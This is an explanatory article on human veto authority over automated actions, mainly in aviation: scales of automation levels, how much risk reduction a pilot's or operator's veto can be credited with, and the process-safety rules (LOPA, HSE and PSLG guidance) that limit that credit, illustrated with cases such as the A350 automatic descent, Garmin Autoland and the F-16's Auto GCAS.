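# Human veto over automated actions: levels of authority and the risk reduction they can be credited with

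## What a veto is and what it means to credit it

A human veto lets a person cancel an automated system's action, which goes ahead unless the person cancels it in time. Versions of it exist in aircraft, road vehicles and weapons. Safety assessors may count the person as a safeguard and therefore accept automation that makes more mistakes than they otherwise would.

The Airbus A350 airliner has a veto of this kind for loss of cabin pressure. When the pressure falls below a set limit, the pilots get an alert. If they do not react within 15 seconds, the autopilot takes the aircraft down to a safe altitude (Airbus, 2018). The countdown starts when the cabin altitude, the height at which the open air has the same pressure as the cabin, exceeds 14,000 feet, according to Airbus' *Technical solutions and design enhancements* (2017), a set of safety seminar slides. The aircraft also moves three nautical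 miles to one side and transmits the emergency code 7700, and the crew can intervene at any time. In the version FlightGlobal reported while Airbus was still considering the idea, the sidestep kept the aircraft clear of other traffic on the airway, and the pilots could stop the descent by cancelling the warning or taking control.

At this level of authority, the pilot-can-veto level, silence counts as permission. At a consent level, the system would propose the descent and do nothing until a pilot approved it. Airbus had a strong reason to avoid the consent level here, because unconscious pilots cannot approve a descent. In August 2005 an airliner climbed out of Larnaca with a pressurisation failure that the crew did not detect. The pilots lost consciousness from lack of oxygen, and the aircraft flew on under autopilot until it ran out of fuel and crashed near Athens with 121 people on board.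 Airbus' *Safety Innovation #9* (2023) recounts the accident and adds that, depending on altitude, people may have 15 seconds or less of useful consciousness after a loss of pressure.

This choice makes silence hard to interpret. Pilots who do nothing may have checked the situation and agreed, missed the alert, or passed out. The first real use of Garmin's Autoland, a system that lands a small aircraft when its pilot cannot, is an example. On 20 December 2025, a King Air lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet over Colorado, and the system engaged automatically. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that neither pilot was incapacitated. According to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, they had put on their oxygen masks and chose to leave the system in control. But the automatic radio messages referred to pilot incapacitation,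 and early news reports repeated the error.

Autoland also illustrates the difference between a veto and an override, which stops or reverses an action after it has begun. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority (2024), the system takes control 0 to 10 seconds after someone presses the button, or two minutes after automatic activation. Cancelling during that delay is a veto, while pressing the autopilot disconnect button later, which remains possible throughout, is an override. The veto window runs from the first sign that an action is coming to the last moment at which cancelling it still prevents harm. It need not end with the countdown, since a pilot who stops a mistaken descent in its first seconds may still be in time.

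An automatic descent system can fail by descending when cabin pressure is normal (a wrong action) or by not descending after a real loss of pressure (a missed action). A veto can stop only the wrong action, and it adds the risk of a false veto, in which a pilot cancels a necessary descent. An assessor therefore has to examine the two failures separately, because a pilot who can prevent a wrong action can also cause a missed one.

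### Hazards and targets

In safety engineering, a hazard is a state that can lead to harm. The usual term in civil aviation is failure condition. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets out how to grade these conditions for large aircraft. It is an advisory circular that describes one accepted way of meeting the certification rule. A condition's severity class depends on its effects, and each class from minor upwards has a safety target, which is the highest acceptable average probability of a condition in that class.

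| Severity class | Effect on the aircraft and its occupants | Effect on the flight crew | Target per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | None |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, discomfort | Slightly more work | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, distress, possibly injuries | Discomfort or significantly more work | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Distress or overload that makes their work unreliable | 10⁻⁷ |
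| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacitation | 10⁻⁹ |

A target of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour means once in 10 million flight hours. The figures are orders of magnitude, and for the two strictest targets the FAA may accept a calculated result up to three times the target. In addition, no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however improbable that failure is.

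The hazardous row matters to anyone counting on a human because one mark of that class is a crew too overloaded to be relied on to do their tasks accurately or completely. A veto before the action starts relies on pilots in an ordinary state, while an override may rely on pilots whom the action has already put under strain.

The numbers come from the Concorde programme of the 1960s. British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system-related accidents. It proved impractical to check that total one hazard at a time, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA still uses these values, but it warns that they are not accident-rate goals and that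 a calculated 10⁻⁹ is not sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

An autopilot works continuously, so a failure rate per hour describes it well. An emergency function sits idle until something calls for it, so its failure figure is a probability per demand, where a demand is any occasion that calls for the function. Suppose that cabins lose pressure once in 100,000 flight hours and that an automatic descent fails to start on one demand in 1,000. A pressure loss with no automatic descent then occurs once in 100 million flight hours. The same automation can need a rate per hour for unwanted descents, which can occur at any time in flight, and a probability per demand for missed descents, which can occur only when the cabin has lost pressure.

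Averaging risk over a whole flight can also hide a short period of danger. If a failure matters only during landing, averaging its probability over a ten-hour flight makes it look ten times rarer than on a one-hour flight, though the landing is no safer. The FAA circular therefore applies the target per flight in such cases, so a probability of 10⁻⁷ per landing counts as 10⁻⁷ per hour, however long the flight.

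### The credit sum

A safeguard is anything that stops a hazard from turning into harm. Crew procedures have long counted as safeguards, and the FAA circular lists them among the principles of fail-safe design, along with backup systems and physical separation. Crediting a safeguard means including it in the accident rate calculation as a factor by which it lowers the rate.

For a veto, each wrong action is a demand on the human. The veto failure probability is the chance that the human does not stop a wrong action within the veto window. If every wrong action that nobody stops ends in an accident, then:

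accident rate = rate of wrong actions × veto failure probability

Suppose the safety target is one accident in 10 million hours and a pilot stops nine wrong actions in ten. The veto failure probability is then 0.1, and the credit is 1/0.1 = 10. The automation can produce up to one wrong action per million hours and still meet the target, because 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁷. Without the pilot, the limit would be one per 10 million hours. If the pilot stops only half of the wrong actions, the credit falls to two and the limit is one per 5 million hours.

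All of this holds only if the human's failures are independent of the machine's. The pilot must stop nine in ten of the errors this automation actually makes, in the circumstances where it makes them, not just nine in ten errors in general. If the fault that triggers the wrong action also misleads the pilot, the true credit can fall towards one, which means no risk reduction.

One such fault affected a Qantas Airbus A330 cruising at 40,000 feet in February 2021. The aircraft had two cabin pressure controllers, one in control and one on standby. The controlling unit's pressure sensor had developed a fault that the unit could not detect, so the cabin was slowly losing air. The standby unit, which had its own sensor, triggered a red warning that the cabin altitude was too high, but the cockpit display kept showing normal-looking data from the faulty unit. *Cabin depressurisation involving Airbus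 A330, VH-EBK* (2023), a report by the Australian accident investigator, ATSB, describes how the pilots looked for evidence to confirm the warning and consulted a manual, which the captain found contradictory. They put on their masks about seven minutes after the warning and began to descend five minutes later. The display changed only during the descent, when it showed a cabin altitude of about 12,400 feet, and the pilots then turned the precautionary descent into an emergency one.

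No automatic descent was involved, and the warning was correct. The case is still relevant to vetoes because, if a countdown to an automatic descent had been running, a crew who trusted that display would have had a reason to cancel a descent they needed.

AeroInside's *Indonesia AirAsia A320 near Perth on Oct 15th 2017* summarises the Australian findings on an aircraft whose malfunctioning controller put too much pressure into the cabin and then produced intermittent alerts of excess cabin altitude, the warning for too little pressure. The crew followed the procedure and flew an emergency descent. Pilots trained to obey an alert are poorly placed to veto an automatic system that acts on the same alert.

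Under the FAA circular, applicants should look for common causes of this sort, including sensors that supply several systems and events that disable both a system and its safeguard. The circular also treats multiple failures as a single failure unless someone can show that they are independent. Applied to a veto, this principle requires whoever claims the credit to show that the machine's error and the pilot's failure to catch it are independent. Until then, the two should count as one event, and the factor of ten cannot be claimed.

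A human can also affect the assessment through the severity class. The circular lets an applicant treat the crew's ability to recognise a condition and reduce its effects as an alleviating factor, though not as a replacement for sound system design. If that moved a condition from hazardous to major, the target would loosen a hundredfold, from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵. An assessor who lowered the class because pilots would cancel the action, and then divided the accident rate by ten for the same reason, would count the pilots' veto twice.

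### Reliability numbers and assurance levels

The sum above gives a reliability figure of one wrong action per million hours. Figures like this suit parts that break or wear out, because engineers can collect failure rates for valves and circuit boards from service records and combine them into a figure for the whole system.

Conventional software does not wear out. Its faults are mistakes in the requirements, design or code, and they are present from the first flight. Testers may be able to try everything in a simple system and correct the faults they find, but the FAA circular notes that in a complex system they may be unable to identify all the possible states, or the number of tests may be impractical. Even the relaxed figure in the example is hard to observe directly, since a million hours is about 114 years of continuous running.

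Aviation controls software through development assurance, which is planned and systematic work to find and correct mistakes until there is adequate confidence that the system meets its safety objectives. Development assurance levels (DALs) grade the rigour of that work from A, the most demanding, to E. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that the prevailing software guidelines intentionally avoid failure probabilities. Developers of conventional systems use the severity of a failure's effects to set numerical targets for the hardware and a level of rigour for the software. Level A software has no failure rate attached, so it is a mistake to read "level A" as "10⁻⁹ per hour". For the same reason, a credit of ten does not by itself determine how much less rigorous the software development may be.

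Components that developers train on data are a different case, and Pai expects regulators to require both a level and a number for them. A trained network that no longer learns is as repeatable as any other program: the same image always gives the same answer. But it will usually be wrong on some inputs that were absent from its training data, even if its developers followed every step correctly. Its failure probability is the combined probability of all the inputs on which it gives a wrong answer:

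probability of failure = sum over all inputs of (probability of the input × 1 if the answer is wrong, 0 if it is right)

The result depends on where and when the aircraft flies as well as on the network, because the airport and season affect how often the difficult inputs occur. This is also a reason to be careful about assuming that the camera and the pilot fail independently, since both may fail to read a sign half hidden by fog.

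### Where the factor of ten comes from

The example assumed that the pilot succeeds nine times in ten, and aviation guidance does not supply a figure to replace that assumption. The FAA circular says that quantitative assessments of the probability of crew error "are not currently considered feasible". If specialists judge that the crew will recognise the indication and that the response does not overload them, the analysis may assume that the crew carries it out. If the crew cannot perform the necessary task satisfactorily, the applicant has to change the task or the system. Taken literally, this guidance does not allow an analysis to credit a pilot with a nine-in-ten chance of success.

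The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) treats the pilot's role, including whether the pilot must monitor and correct the automation, as a significant factor in setting the automation's reliability requirements, but it concedes that traditional methods for assessing system failures do not consider the range of pilot behaviour and performance. The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) points out a related difficulty, that aircraft certification mostly assumes a pilot with the skills that current licences require. New automation may change what those skills are.

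The arithmetic is easy, but the input is hard to establish. An assessor who enters 0.1 is claiming that particular people, given a particular warning and a certain number of seconds, will fail to stop the machine only one time in ten when it is wrong. The assessor must support that claim with evidence before crediting the human with a tenfold reduction in risk.

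## How to classify the authority left to the human

An assessor has to establish which actions a pilot can stop, and when, before estimating how often the pilot will stop a wrong one. Researchers and regulators have published several scales for this. Most include a level at which the machine acts unless someone objects, but their wording differs in ways that affect how much time and control the human has.

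### Scales that include a veto

The best-known scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), a review of how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. The scale's ten levels run from a human who does everything to a computer that does everything. In the shortened version that most people quote, level 5 is a consent level, because the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. Level 6 is a pilot-can-veto level, because the computer allows the human "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". At level 7, the computer acts first and informs the human afterwards.

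The original wording of level 6 gave the human more time. According to *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), the computer selected an action and informed the human "in plenty of time to stop it". A one-second countdown could satisfy the shortened version but hardly the original. The three-page 1978 table also set out separate functions for the human and the computer, such as requesting options, approving an action and starting it. Johnson and colleagues note that it had no function for stopping an action, even though level 6 depends on one. An assessor who writes "level 6" in a safety case should therefore state which wording applies and how the human stops the machine.

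*Rules for Fighter Cockpit Automation*, a US Air Force laboratory paper by McDaniel from about 1988, gives a more exact definition. Its scale has ten levels above fully manual control. At level 6, "consent automation", the system displays its intended action and waits indefinitely for the pilot to enter a "GO" command. At level 7, "optional consent (or fixed delay)", it announces the action, waits for a fixed period and then acts unless the pilot has intervened. McDaniel calls this intervention an override, but it is a veto because the action has not yet started.

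On McDaniel's scale, you cannot tell from a level's number alone whether the pilot's silence counts as refusal or permission. At levels 4 to 6, the system halts until the pilot responds, so silence counts as refusal. Silence counts as permission from level 7 upwards, but also at level 3, where a sequence of operations runs without pause unless the pilot interrupts it.

Mica Endsley's 1987 scale for advanced cockpits has five levels and places the veto at level 4, which she called monitored artificial intelligence. At that level the system carries out its choice unless the operator vetoes it, whereas at level 3 it needs the operator's consent. Endsley and Esin Kiris kept this distinction in their 1995 version. Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks (PACT), a British scheme for combat aircraft, has six levels, numbered 0 to 5. Its level 4 provides for action unless revoked. A pilot could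 revoke an action before or after it starts, so this phrase alone does not show whether the pilot has a veto or an override.

| Scale | Human must approve | Machine acts unless the human stops it | Next level up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, shortened version | 5 | 6: restricted time to veto | 7: acts, then informs |
| McDaniel | 6: consent automation | 7: optional consent (or fixed delay) | 8: adjustable automation |
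| Endsley | 3: consensual artificial intelligence | 4: monitored artificial intelligence | 5: full automation |
| PACT | 3: in support | 4: direct support | 5: automatic |

None of these scales has a level named "pilot can veto", so an assessor who uses the term should define it by behaviour, as the level at which the action goes ahead unless the pilot cancels it in time. McDaniel also classified systems by how they interact with their operator, not by their internal workings. A simple timer and a neural network that both give the pilot 15 seconds to cancel are therefore at the same level, although they may need very different evidence of reliability.

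### EASA's levels

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, has a separate scale for artificial intelligence. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), which is early, non-binding guidance, divides applications into three levels, each with two parts.

| Level | EASA's description | Who decides and acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | The user |
| 1B | Cognitive assistance in decision and action selection | The user, with help in choosing |
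| 2A | Cooperation | The user or the system, which works towards the user's own goal |
| 2B | Collaboration | The user or the system, which work jointly towards a shared goal |
| 3A | Decisions and actions "safeguarded by the human" | The system, while a human monitors it remotely |
| 3B | Non-supervised decisions and actions | The system, with no user involved |

At both parts of level 2, the system can select and carry out actions automatically, but the user keeps "full oversight and override capability" at any time. EASA does not separate consent, veto and override here. Level 2 could therefore include a system that waits for the pilot's approval, one that acts after a 15-second countdown unless the pilot vetoes the action, and one that acts at once but lets the pilot switch it off. Yet only the first would take no action if the pilot did not respond.

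At level 2A (cooperation), the system follows a fixed division of tasks, while at level 2B (collaboration), the user and the system can reassign tasks as the situation changes. EASA gives the example of a descent in which the system manages the speed while the pilot manages the aircraft's attitude and trim and leaves the throttles alone. The pilot still has the authority to override the throttles, but may be slow to notice a wrong setting when busy with something else. Level 2B therefore does not imply a more reliable veto than level 2A.

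At level 3, the system has full authority to make and implement decisions. According to EASA, this also raises the question of who is accountable, because at level 2 the user remains accountable for the operation throughout.

In June 2026, EASA published a draft of the next version, Proposed Issue 03, and took comments until 12 August. According to the announcement (EASA, 2026), the draft extends the guidance to level 3, where the user may be present remotely or not at all. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) also lists a level 0, for systems that gather and analyse information without interacting with a user or contributing to a decision. Level 2 still means automatic decisions or actions under human oversight.

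The human's role at Level 3A may have narrowed. In Issue 02, the human monitors the system remotely. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft's opening chapters, the remote human now steps in only when the system raises an alert. If so, that person can help only with problems the system detects. If the system took a wrong action with full confidence, it would raise no alert, and nobody would be watching to veto it. The blog post also describes "delegated oversight", in which an independent automated system does the monitoring. This might be a useful safeguard, but it would need its own reliability figure, not one based on human performance.

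Because the definitions are still changing, a safety case should cite both the issue number and the level. EASA's conference paper also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

### Five questions

An assessor can classify a system without first choosing a scale by asking five questions about each automated action:

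1. Does silence mean refusal or permission? The label on the button is not a reliable guide, because a system that asks for approval but proceeds after 30 seconds without an answer is a veto system.
2. Does the veto come before or after the action starts? Cancelling a descent during the countdown leaves the aircraft in level flight. Stopping it later means recovering from a descent. Where a system allows both, the assessor should record them separately.
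3. How long is the window? McDaniel's rules require the cockpit to display the time remaining whenever a delay is involved.
4. What can the human see that the machine does not supply? This could be the view outside, an instrument with its own sensor or a call from air traffic control. Without any such source, pilots can check the machine's decision only against the machine's own data.
5. What state follows a veto? McDaniel's rules require an interrupted function to hold a safe or neutral state until the pilot makes a first control input. The assessor should also check whether the system will try the same action again.

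The last question is easy to overlook. McDaniel describes an aircraft whose manual backup was so difficult to fly that crews lost some aircraft while practising with it. The switch to manual control was also prone to failure and might engage only part of the backup. He concluded that this backup was riskier than having none. A veto that leaves the pilot with such an aircraft does not prevent harm, even if the pilot presses the button in time.

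The A350's automatic descent starts if the pilots do nothing, and they can intervene before or after it begins. Cancelling it leaves the aircraft at its cruising altitude, which is safe if the cabin pressure is normal but very dangerous if it is not.

When a pressure sensor triggers an automatic descent, the pilots can recognise a false alarm only if they have a pressure reading from another source. A classification that recorded only "pilot can veto, 15 seconds" would not show whether they have one.

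### A ground collision system that restricts the pilot

The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. According to the military aviation website Fighter Sweep, the system uses a digital terrain map to work out the aircraft's position relative to the ground. If it detects a collision course, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). One purpose is to save pilots who have lost consciousness in a hard manoeuvre, so a lack of response from the pilot has to count as permission.

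The ground collision system acts very late because fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, and an early recovery would interrupt them. The FAA VAIL project documents how such software can choose the moment. The computer predicts several escape paths, such as a straight pull-up and a left turn, and marks each path when it no longer keeps the aircraft clear of the terrain by the required margin. It acts only when it has marked every path, and it flies the one that remained clear the longest. Pausing then to let the pilot object would use up part of the safety margin that the recovery depends on.

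The early test team nevertheless let pilots override the system at any time, because pilots were adamant about keeping final authority over their aircraft. In NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)*, a page from the Dutch aerospace research centre, Mark Skoog of the test programme recalls that a 0.3-second override could make the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude. Because of these results, the team locked pilots out of roll and yaw during a recovery. Pilots can still pull up harder, within limits, and they can switch the system off with a paddle at the base of the control stick or by pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force.

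This arrangement is a partial override, because the pilot can end the recovery but cannot steer the aircraft sideways during it. It does not fit neatly into the usual scales. The shortened version of Sheridan and Verplank's level 7, in which the computer acts and then informs the human, is close but omits any power to stop the action. PACT's "action unless revoked" covers the paddle switch but not the locked controls.

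It also conflicts with the position of the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, on airline aircraft. IFALPA's *Crew Awareness of and Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path and Energy* states that pilots should be able to take over full control whenever they wish, without exceptional skill, alertness or strength. The Auto GCAS tests are evidence against applying this principle to every function, because even a brief intervention removed much of the protection when the recovery was right.

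The override has a different value when the recovery is wrong. Suppose an error in the terrain map makes the aircraft pull up over flat ground. In daylight, the pilot can see there is no hill ahead and press the paddle, and has some time to do so because the aircraft is climbing away from the ground. At night or in cloud, the pilot may have only a display that draws on the same faulty map. If another aircraft is flying just above, the pull-up could cause a collision before the pilot reacts. An assessor would have to examine these situations separately and might credit the override in the first but not in the others.

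Pressing the paddle after a correct recovery has begun can return control to the pilot when the aircraft is seconds from the ground. The system has no neutral state to hold at that point. The fifth question therefore has opposite answers for correct and incorrect recoveries, and the pilot may have less than a second to tell which kind is under way.

### Emergency autoland and the absent pilot

According to *ATM Consideration*, a paper from the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), emergency autoland systems such as Garmin's can transmit an emergency code, descend, navigate and land. In some cases, they can also send their planned actions to controllers.

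Under McDaniel's rule for fighters, an automatic function must query an incapacitated pilot and receive no response before it takes over. The pilot's silence both permits the takeover and serves as evidence that it is necessary. The Colorado flight showed that this evidence can mislead.

Whether anyone can veto a wrong action depends on when the error occurs. If Garmin's system activates by itself while the pilot is well, the pilot has two minutes to cancel, can see the whole cockpit and can easily take back control of the aircraft. This counts as a level at which the pilot can veto, with a fairly long window, and the veto may deserve substantial credit.

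But if the pilot really is unconscious and the system selects an unsuitable runway, nobody on board can judge the choice. A passenger might be able to reach the disconnect button, but pressing it would leave the aircraft with no one able to fly it. For this error, the system is at the top of any automation scale, equivalent to EASA's level 3B. An assessor who classified the whole system as "pilot can veto" and applied one reduction factor to all of its errors would underestimate the risk of this one, because the unconscious pilot cannot veto it.

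Partial incapacitation falls between these cases. A pilot short of oxygen may still be able to press a button but be too confused to realise that the automated action is needed. The danger is then a false veto rather than silence, and the system may be unable to distinguish that veto from a sound decision by a healthy pilot.

### A window too short to use

Some systems offer a veto that few people could use. McDaniel estimated that a pilot who continuously watches an automated function can intervene in about one second. A pilot attending to something else needs several seconds, because he must first notice the problem, work out what has failed and decide what to do.

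If a system announces an action three seconds before carrying it out, and a cancellation takes half a second to take effect, the pilot has 2.5 seconds to cancel. A pilot who was already watching for the action may succeed, but one who was reading a checklist probably will not. Under the rules summarised in IFALPA's *Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, airline pilots have five seconds to begin a trained response to a specific instruction from a collision warning. Deciding whether a machine is wrong is likely to take longer than following an instruction.

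The three-second system meets the shortened definition of level 6, but for a busy pilot it works like level 7, because the action has begun by the time the pilot can respond. The assessor should classify it by what the pilot can do in the situation where the wrong action is likely to occur. If the pilot could be busy then, the system has no usable veto before the action starts, and any credit would have to come from an override afterwards.

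McDaniel pointed out that if the pilot has to watch continuously, the automation does not free the pilot's attention for other tasks. A better remedy might be to announce the action earlier or begin with a gentle phase that the pilot can easily reverse. If neither is possible, his rules call for redundant automation or a manual backup for critical functions, especially where the pilot's reaction time is too long. He also wanted a system in this position to put itself into a safe state until the pilot can take control.

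### Objections to levels, and why regulators keep them

These cases support a long-standing objection that a single number on a scale of automation combines things an assessor needs to keep apart. Thomas Sheridan helped revise his own scale in 2000, when he, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens divided automation into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the action. Each function can have its own level.

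This division would help with the A350 descent. The machine acquires the pressure reading, compares it with a limit and decides to descend, and the pilots can veto only the last function, carrying out the action. An assessor who records each function separately can see that the pilots' veto depends on information from the machine, which a single level 6 for the whole system would hide.

Johnson and colleagues think even four functions are not enough, because the approach still neglects how the human and the machine depend on each other. They also doubt that the levels form a true order. A computer that only lists options seems to have less authority than one that chooses between them, but it may hold most of the power if it filters the list and the human has no other way to learn the options. Similarly, a machine that selects everything the pilot sees may hold most of the power even if the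 pilot can veto its actions.

They also object that later researchers applied Sheridan and Verplank's table to whole systems, although its title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Autoland shows the problem, because its activation and its choice of runway are separate steps, and different people are available to object to each.

Shneiderman (2020) criticises the assumption that more automation must mean less human control. He treats the two as separate dimensions and argues that designers should aim for high levels of both. The A350 descent arguably achieves this when the pilots are conscious, because the whole manoeuvre is automatic and the crew can intervene at any time. High levels of both are not always possible, however. In the Auto GCAS tests, giving pilots more control made the recovery less effective.

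A level of authority may not predict how people will perform. In twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, Jamieson and Skraaning found that human factors models were of little use in predicting performance. Their experience does not come from cockpits, but it is a good reason not to attach a standard success rate to each level, such as assuming that a human at level 6 will stop nine wrong actions in ten.

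The FAA's 2025 framework classifies automation by task, rather than by whole aircraft, into four categories. Assistive automation helps the pilot perform a task. Supervised automation performs the task, but the pilot must monitor it and be ready to correct it or take over. Alternative automation needs no supervision while operating, although the pilot can also perform the task and may have to in some conditions. Autonomous automation needs no supervision and gives the pilot no means of performing the task.

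The FAA has no separate category for vetoes, and the same veto button could appear in more than one of its four categories. An automatic descent reliable enough to need no monitoring would be alternative automation, and its cancel button would be an additional protection. If the manufacturer built less reliable automation because it relied on the pilots to catch wrong descents, the pilots would have to monitor it. The descent would then be supervised automation, even if the cockpit looked the same. Claiming credit for the veto therefore changes the pilots' job, and their training and procedures have to reflect that.

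Regulators still have good reasons to use levels or categories. EASA uses its levels to determine which objectives apply to a product, and the boundary between levels 2 and 3 marks where accountability needs new rules. The FAA considers its categories useful for setting reliability requirements and pilot qualifications. A regulator that handles many applications needs a quick way to sort them, and a manufacturer needs to know early which requirements to expect. Sheridan and Verplank's levels also began modestly, as a description of the range of design options.

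The objections apply mainly when someone uses a level as evidence of safety. A safety case can reasonably state that a descent function is at EASA level 2 and that the pilot can veto it, because the regulator then knows which guidance applies. To justify counting the pilot as a safeguard, the safety case has to answer the five questions separately for each wrong action the pilot is supposed to stop.

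## When a human veto may be credited at all

Aviation has no agreed rules for counting a pilot as a safeguard in a numerical risk estimate. Process safety, which tries to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases at places such as chemical plants and fuel depots, has rules for crediting its operators. They do not bind aircraft manufacturers, and control rooms differ from cockpits, but an assessor can use these rules as tests before asking how often a pilot will succeed.

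### Layer of protection analysis

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a simplified way of calculating whether a plant has enough safeguards. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, developed it in the 1990s with several companies, including Dow. As Chambers (2020) explains in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, the analyst takes one hazardous scenario and lists its initiating events, which are the causes that would lead to harm if nothing stopped them. For each cause, the analyst multiplies its yearly frequency by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed. The analyst then adds the results and compares the total with a target. If the total is too high, the plant needs more or better safeguards.

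Chambers, who works for the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses the example of ships delivering petrol to a storage tank. The site fills tanks about 50 times a year, and one time in 200 somebody opens the valves to the wrong tank, which may already be full. That is 0.25 errors a year, or one every four years. Suppose that an operator fails to respond to the high-level alarm one time in ten, and that a separate automatic shut-off fails one time in 100:

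0.25 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00025 overfills per year

This cause would then produce one overfill every 4,000 years. For a veto, the initiating event is the machine's wrong action, and the pilot is one of the safeguards.

The multiplication works only if the safeguards fail independently of the cause and of each other, so an operator responding to an alarm can get credit for one cause and not for another. In Chambers' example, the high-level alarm uses the same gauge that the operators use to control filling. If the gauge sticks, the alarm never sounds, and the operator's factor for that cause is one, meaning no risk reduction. If the ship pumps too much fuel while the gauge is working, the operator's response to the alarm may be credited.

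### Tests for a human safeguard

In December 2005, an overfilled petrol tank led to a large explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England. Regulators and industry specialists later produced guidance for similar sites, published by the Process Safety Leadership Group as *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009). The guidance treats an alarm response as a chain of four elements: a sensor, a device that announces the alarm, an operator, and the equipment the operator uses to stop the hazard. In a simple layer of protection analysis (LOPA), the operator's response can be credited only if all four are independent of the initiating event and of every other safeguard.

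*HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) lists claims that HSE would reject on these grounds. In one, the operator relies on the control system's sensor and alarm display. In another, the operator stops the hazard with a valve that is part of another safeguard. An aircraft would have the same weakness if its cancel button worked through the computer that had made the wrong decision.

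Independence applies to people too. The simplest approach in the PSLG guidance is to give operators no credit for responding correctly to an alarm that their own mistake caused. Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, explains that whatever caused the mistake, such as fatigue, distraction or a faulty instruction, may still be present when the alarm sounds. Under this approach, a pilot who enters the wrong altitude would earn no credit for cancelling the descent that the aircraft then announces.

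*LOPA and Human Reliability* (Bridges and Clark, 2011) extends the exclusion to everyone in the same workgroup, including supervisors, because colleagues come to trust one another. In a cockpit, this would rule out the co-pilot. The paper allows exceptions, for instance when enough time separates the two actions or when the missed alarm keeps repeating. The PSLG guidance also lets a specialist make a detailed case that people will recover from their own errors. An airline could try to make that case for two pilots who check each other's entries, but it could not simply assume that the second pilot was independent.

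The signal must be clear, and other alarms must not hide it. The site must also write down the correct response and have its operators practise it. Bridges and Clark assume that people will certainly fail to carry out a step that the written procedure omits or that they have not practised enough. An operator must always be present, and HSE would question a claim that ignored the operator's other duties. For a veto, this means pilots must be free to deal with the announcement at the point in the flight when the wrong action is likely.

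Finally, somebody outside the project must be able to check the claim. To justify a success rate of nine in ten, Bridges wants evidence, preferably from drills, that the people concerned can complete the action in time. He disagrees with some organisations that think a procedure and a training programme are enough. Chambers warns that analysts who never leave their desks make wrong assumptions about how operators work, and that HSE may refuse evidence it cannot verify.

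### The limit of ten

An operator who passes these tests can usually be credited with reducing risk by a factor of no more than ten. For an ordinary alarm, the PSLG guidance sets the lowest permissible failure probability at 0.1 and recommends considering a higher probability if the operator is under time pressure. This limit covers the whole chain from sensor to operator response, so a very reliable sensor cannot raise the credit above ten.

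These rules are based on IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries. These systems use sensors, logic and equipment such as valves to bring a plant to a safe state. The standard grades their reliability in safety integrity levels (SILs). SIL 1 corresponds to a credit for reducing risk by a factor of more than 10 and up to 100, and SIL 2 begins above 100. The British edition is BS EN 61511, and HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* explains how inspectors should apply it to alarms.

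| Credit claimed for an alarm response | What the rules require |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 | More documentation, training, maintenance and testing than for a general alarm |
| More than 10, up to 100 | Treatment as a safety instrumented system under IEC 61511, including the operator |
| More than 100 | Not available if the response depends on an operator, according to PSLG |

Even the lower band requires work by the site. *Final element failure alarms* (Kemble, 2022) lists what the alarm management standard IEC 62682 calls for when an alarm protects human life. The site must test the alarm periodically and formally train operators before they take responsibility for it. If the alarm is out of service for more than one shift, the site normally has to arrange a substitute.

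A claimed risk reduction factor above ten needs a formal assessment of the equipment and the person together. Under the PSLG guidance, a specialist must estimate the probability of human error at each of four steps: observing the alarm, diagnosing the problem, planning a response and carrying it out. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, likewise includes the operator's action in its definition of a *Safety Related Alarm*, which requires a failure probability below 0.1.

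Ten is a maximum, and these rules do not make it the default. HSE expressly leaves open how reliable an assessor should assume an operator's performance to be.

### Why practitioners disagree

*Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* (2013), a conference paper, describes a wide split in practice, with some practitioners allowing an alarm response no credit and others claiming a risk reduction factor of more than ten. Bridges and Clark acknowledge a practical reason for allowing none, which is that human failure rates are hard to estimate and hard to measure at a particular site. Bridges, however, thinks that a person can be a very good safeguard, partly because operators can recognise a false alarm and avoid shutting down a plant needlessly.

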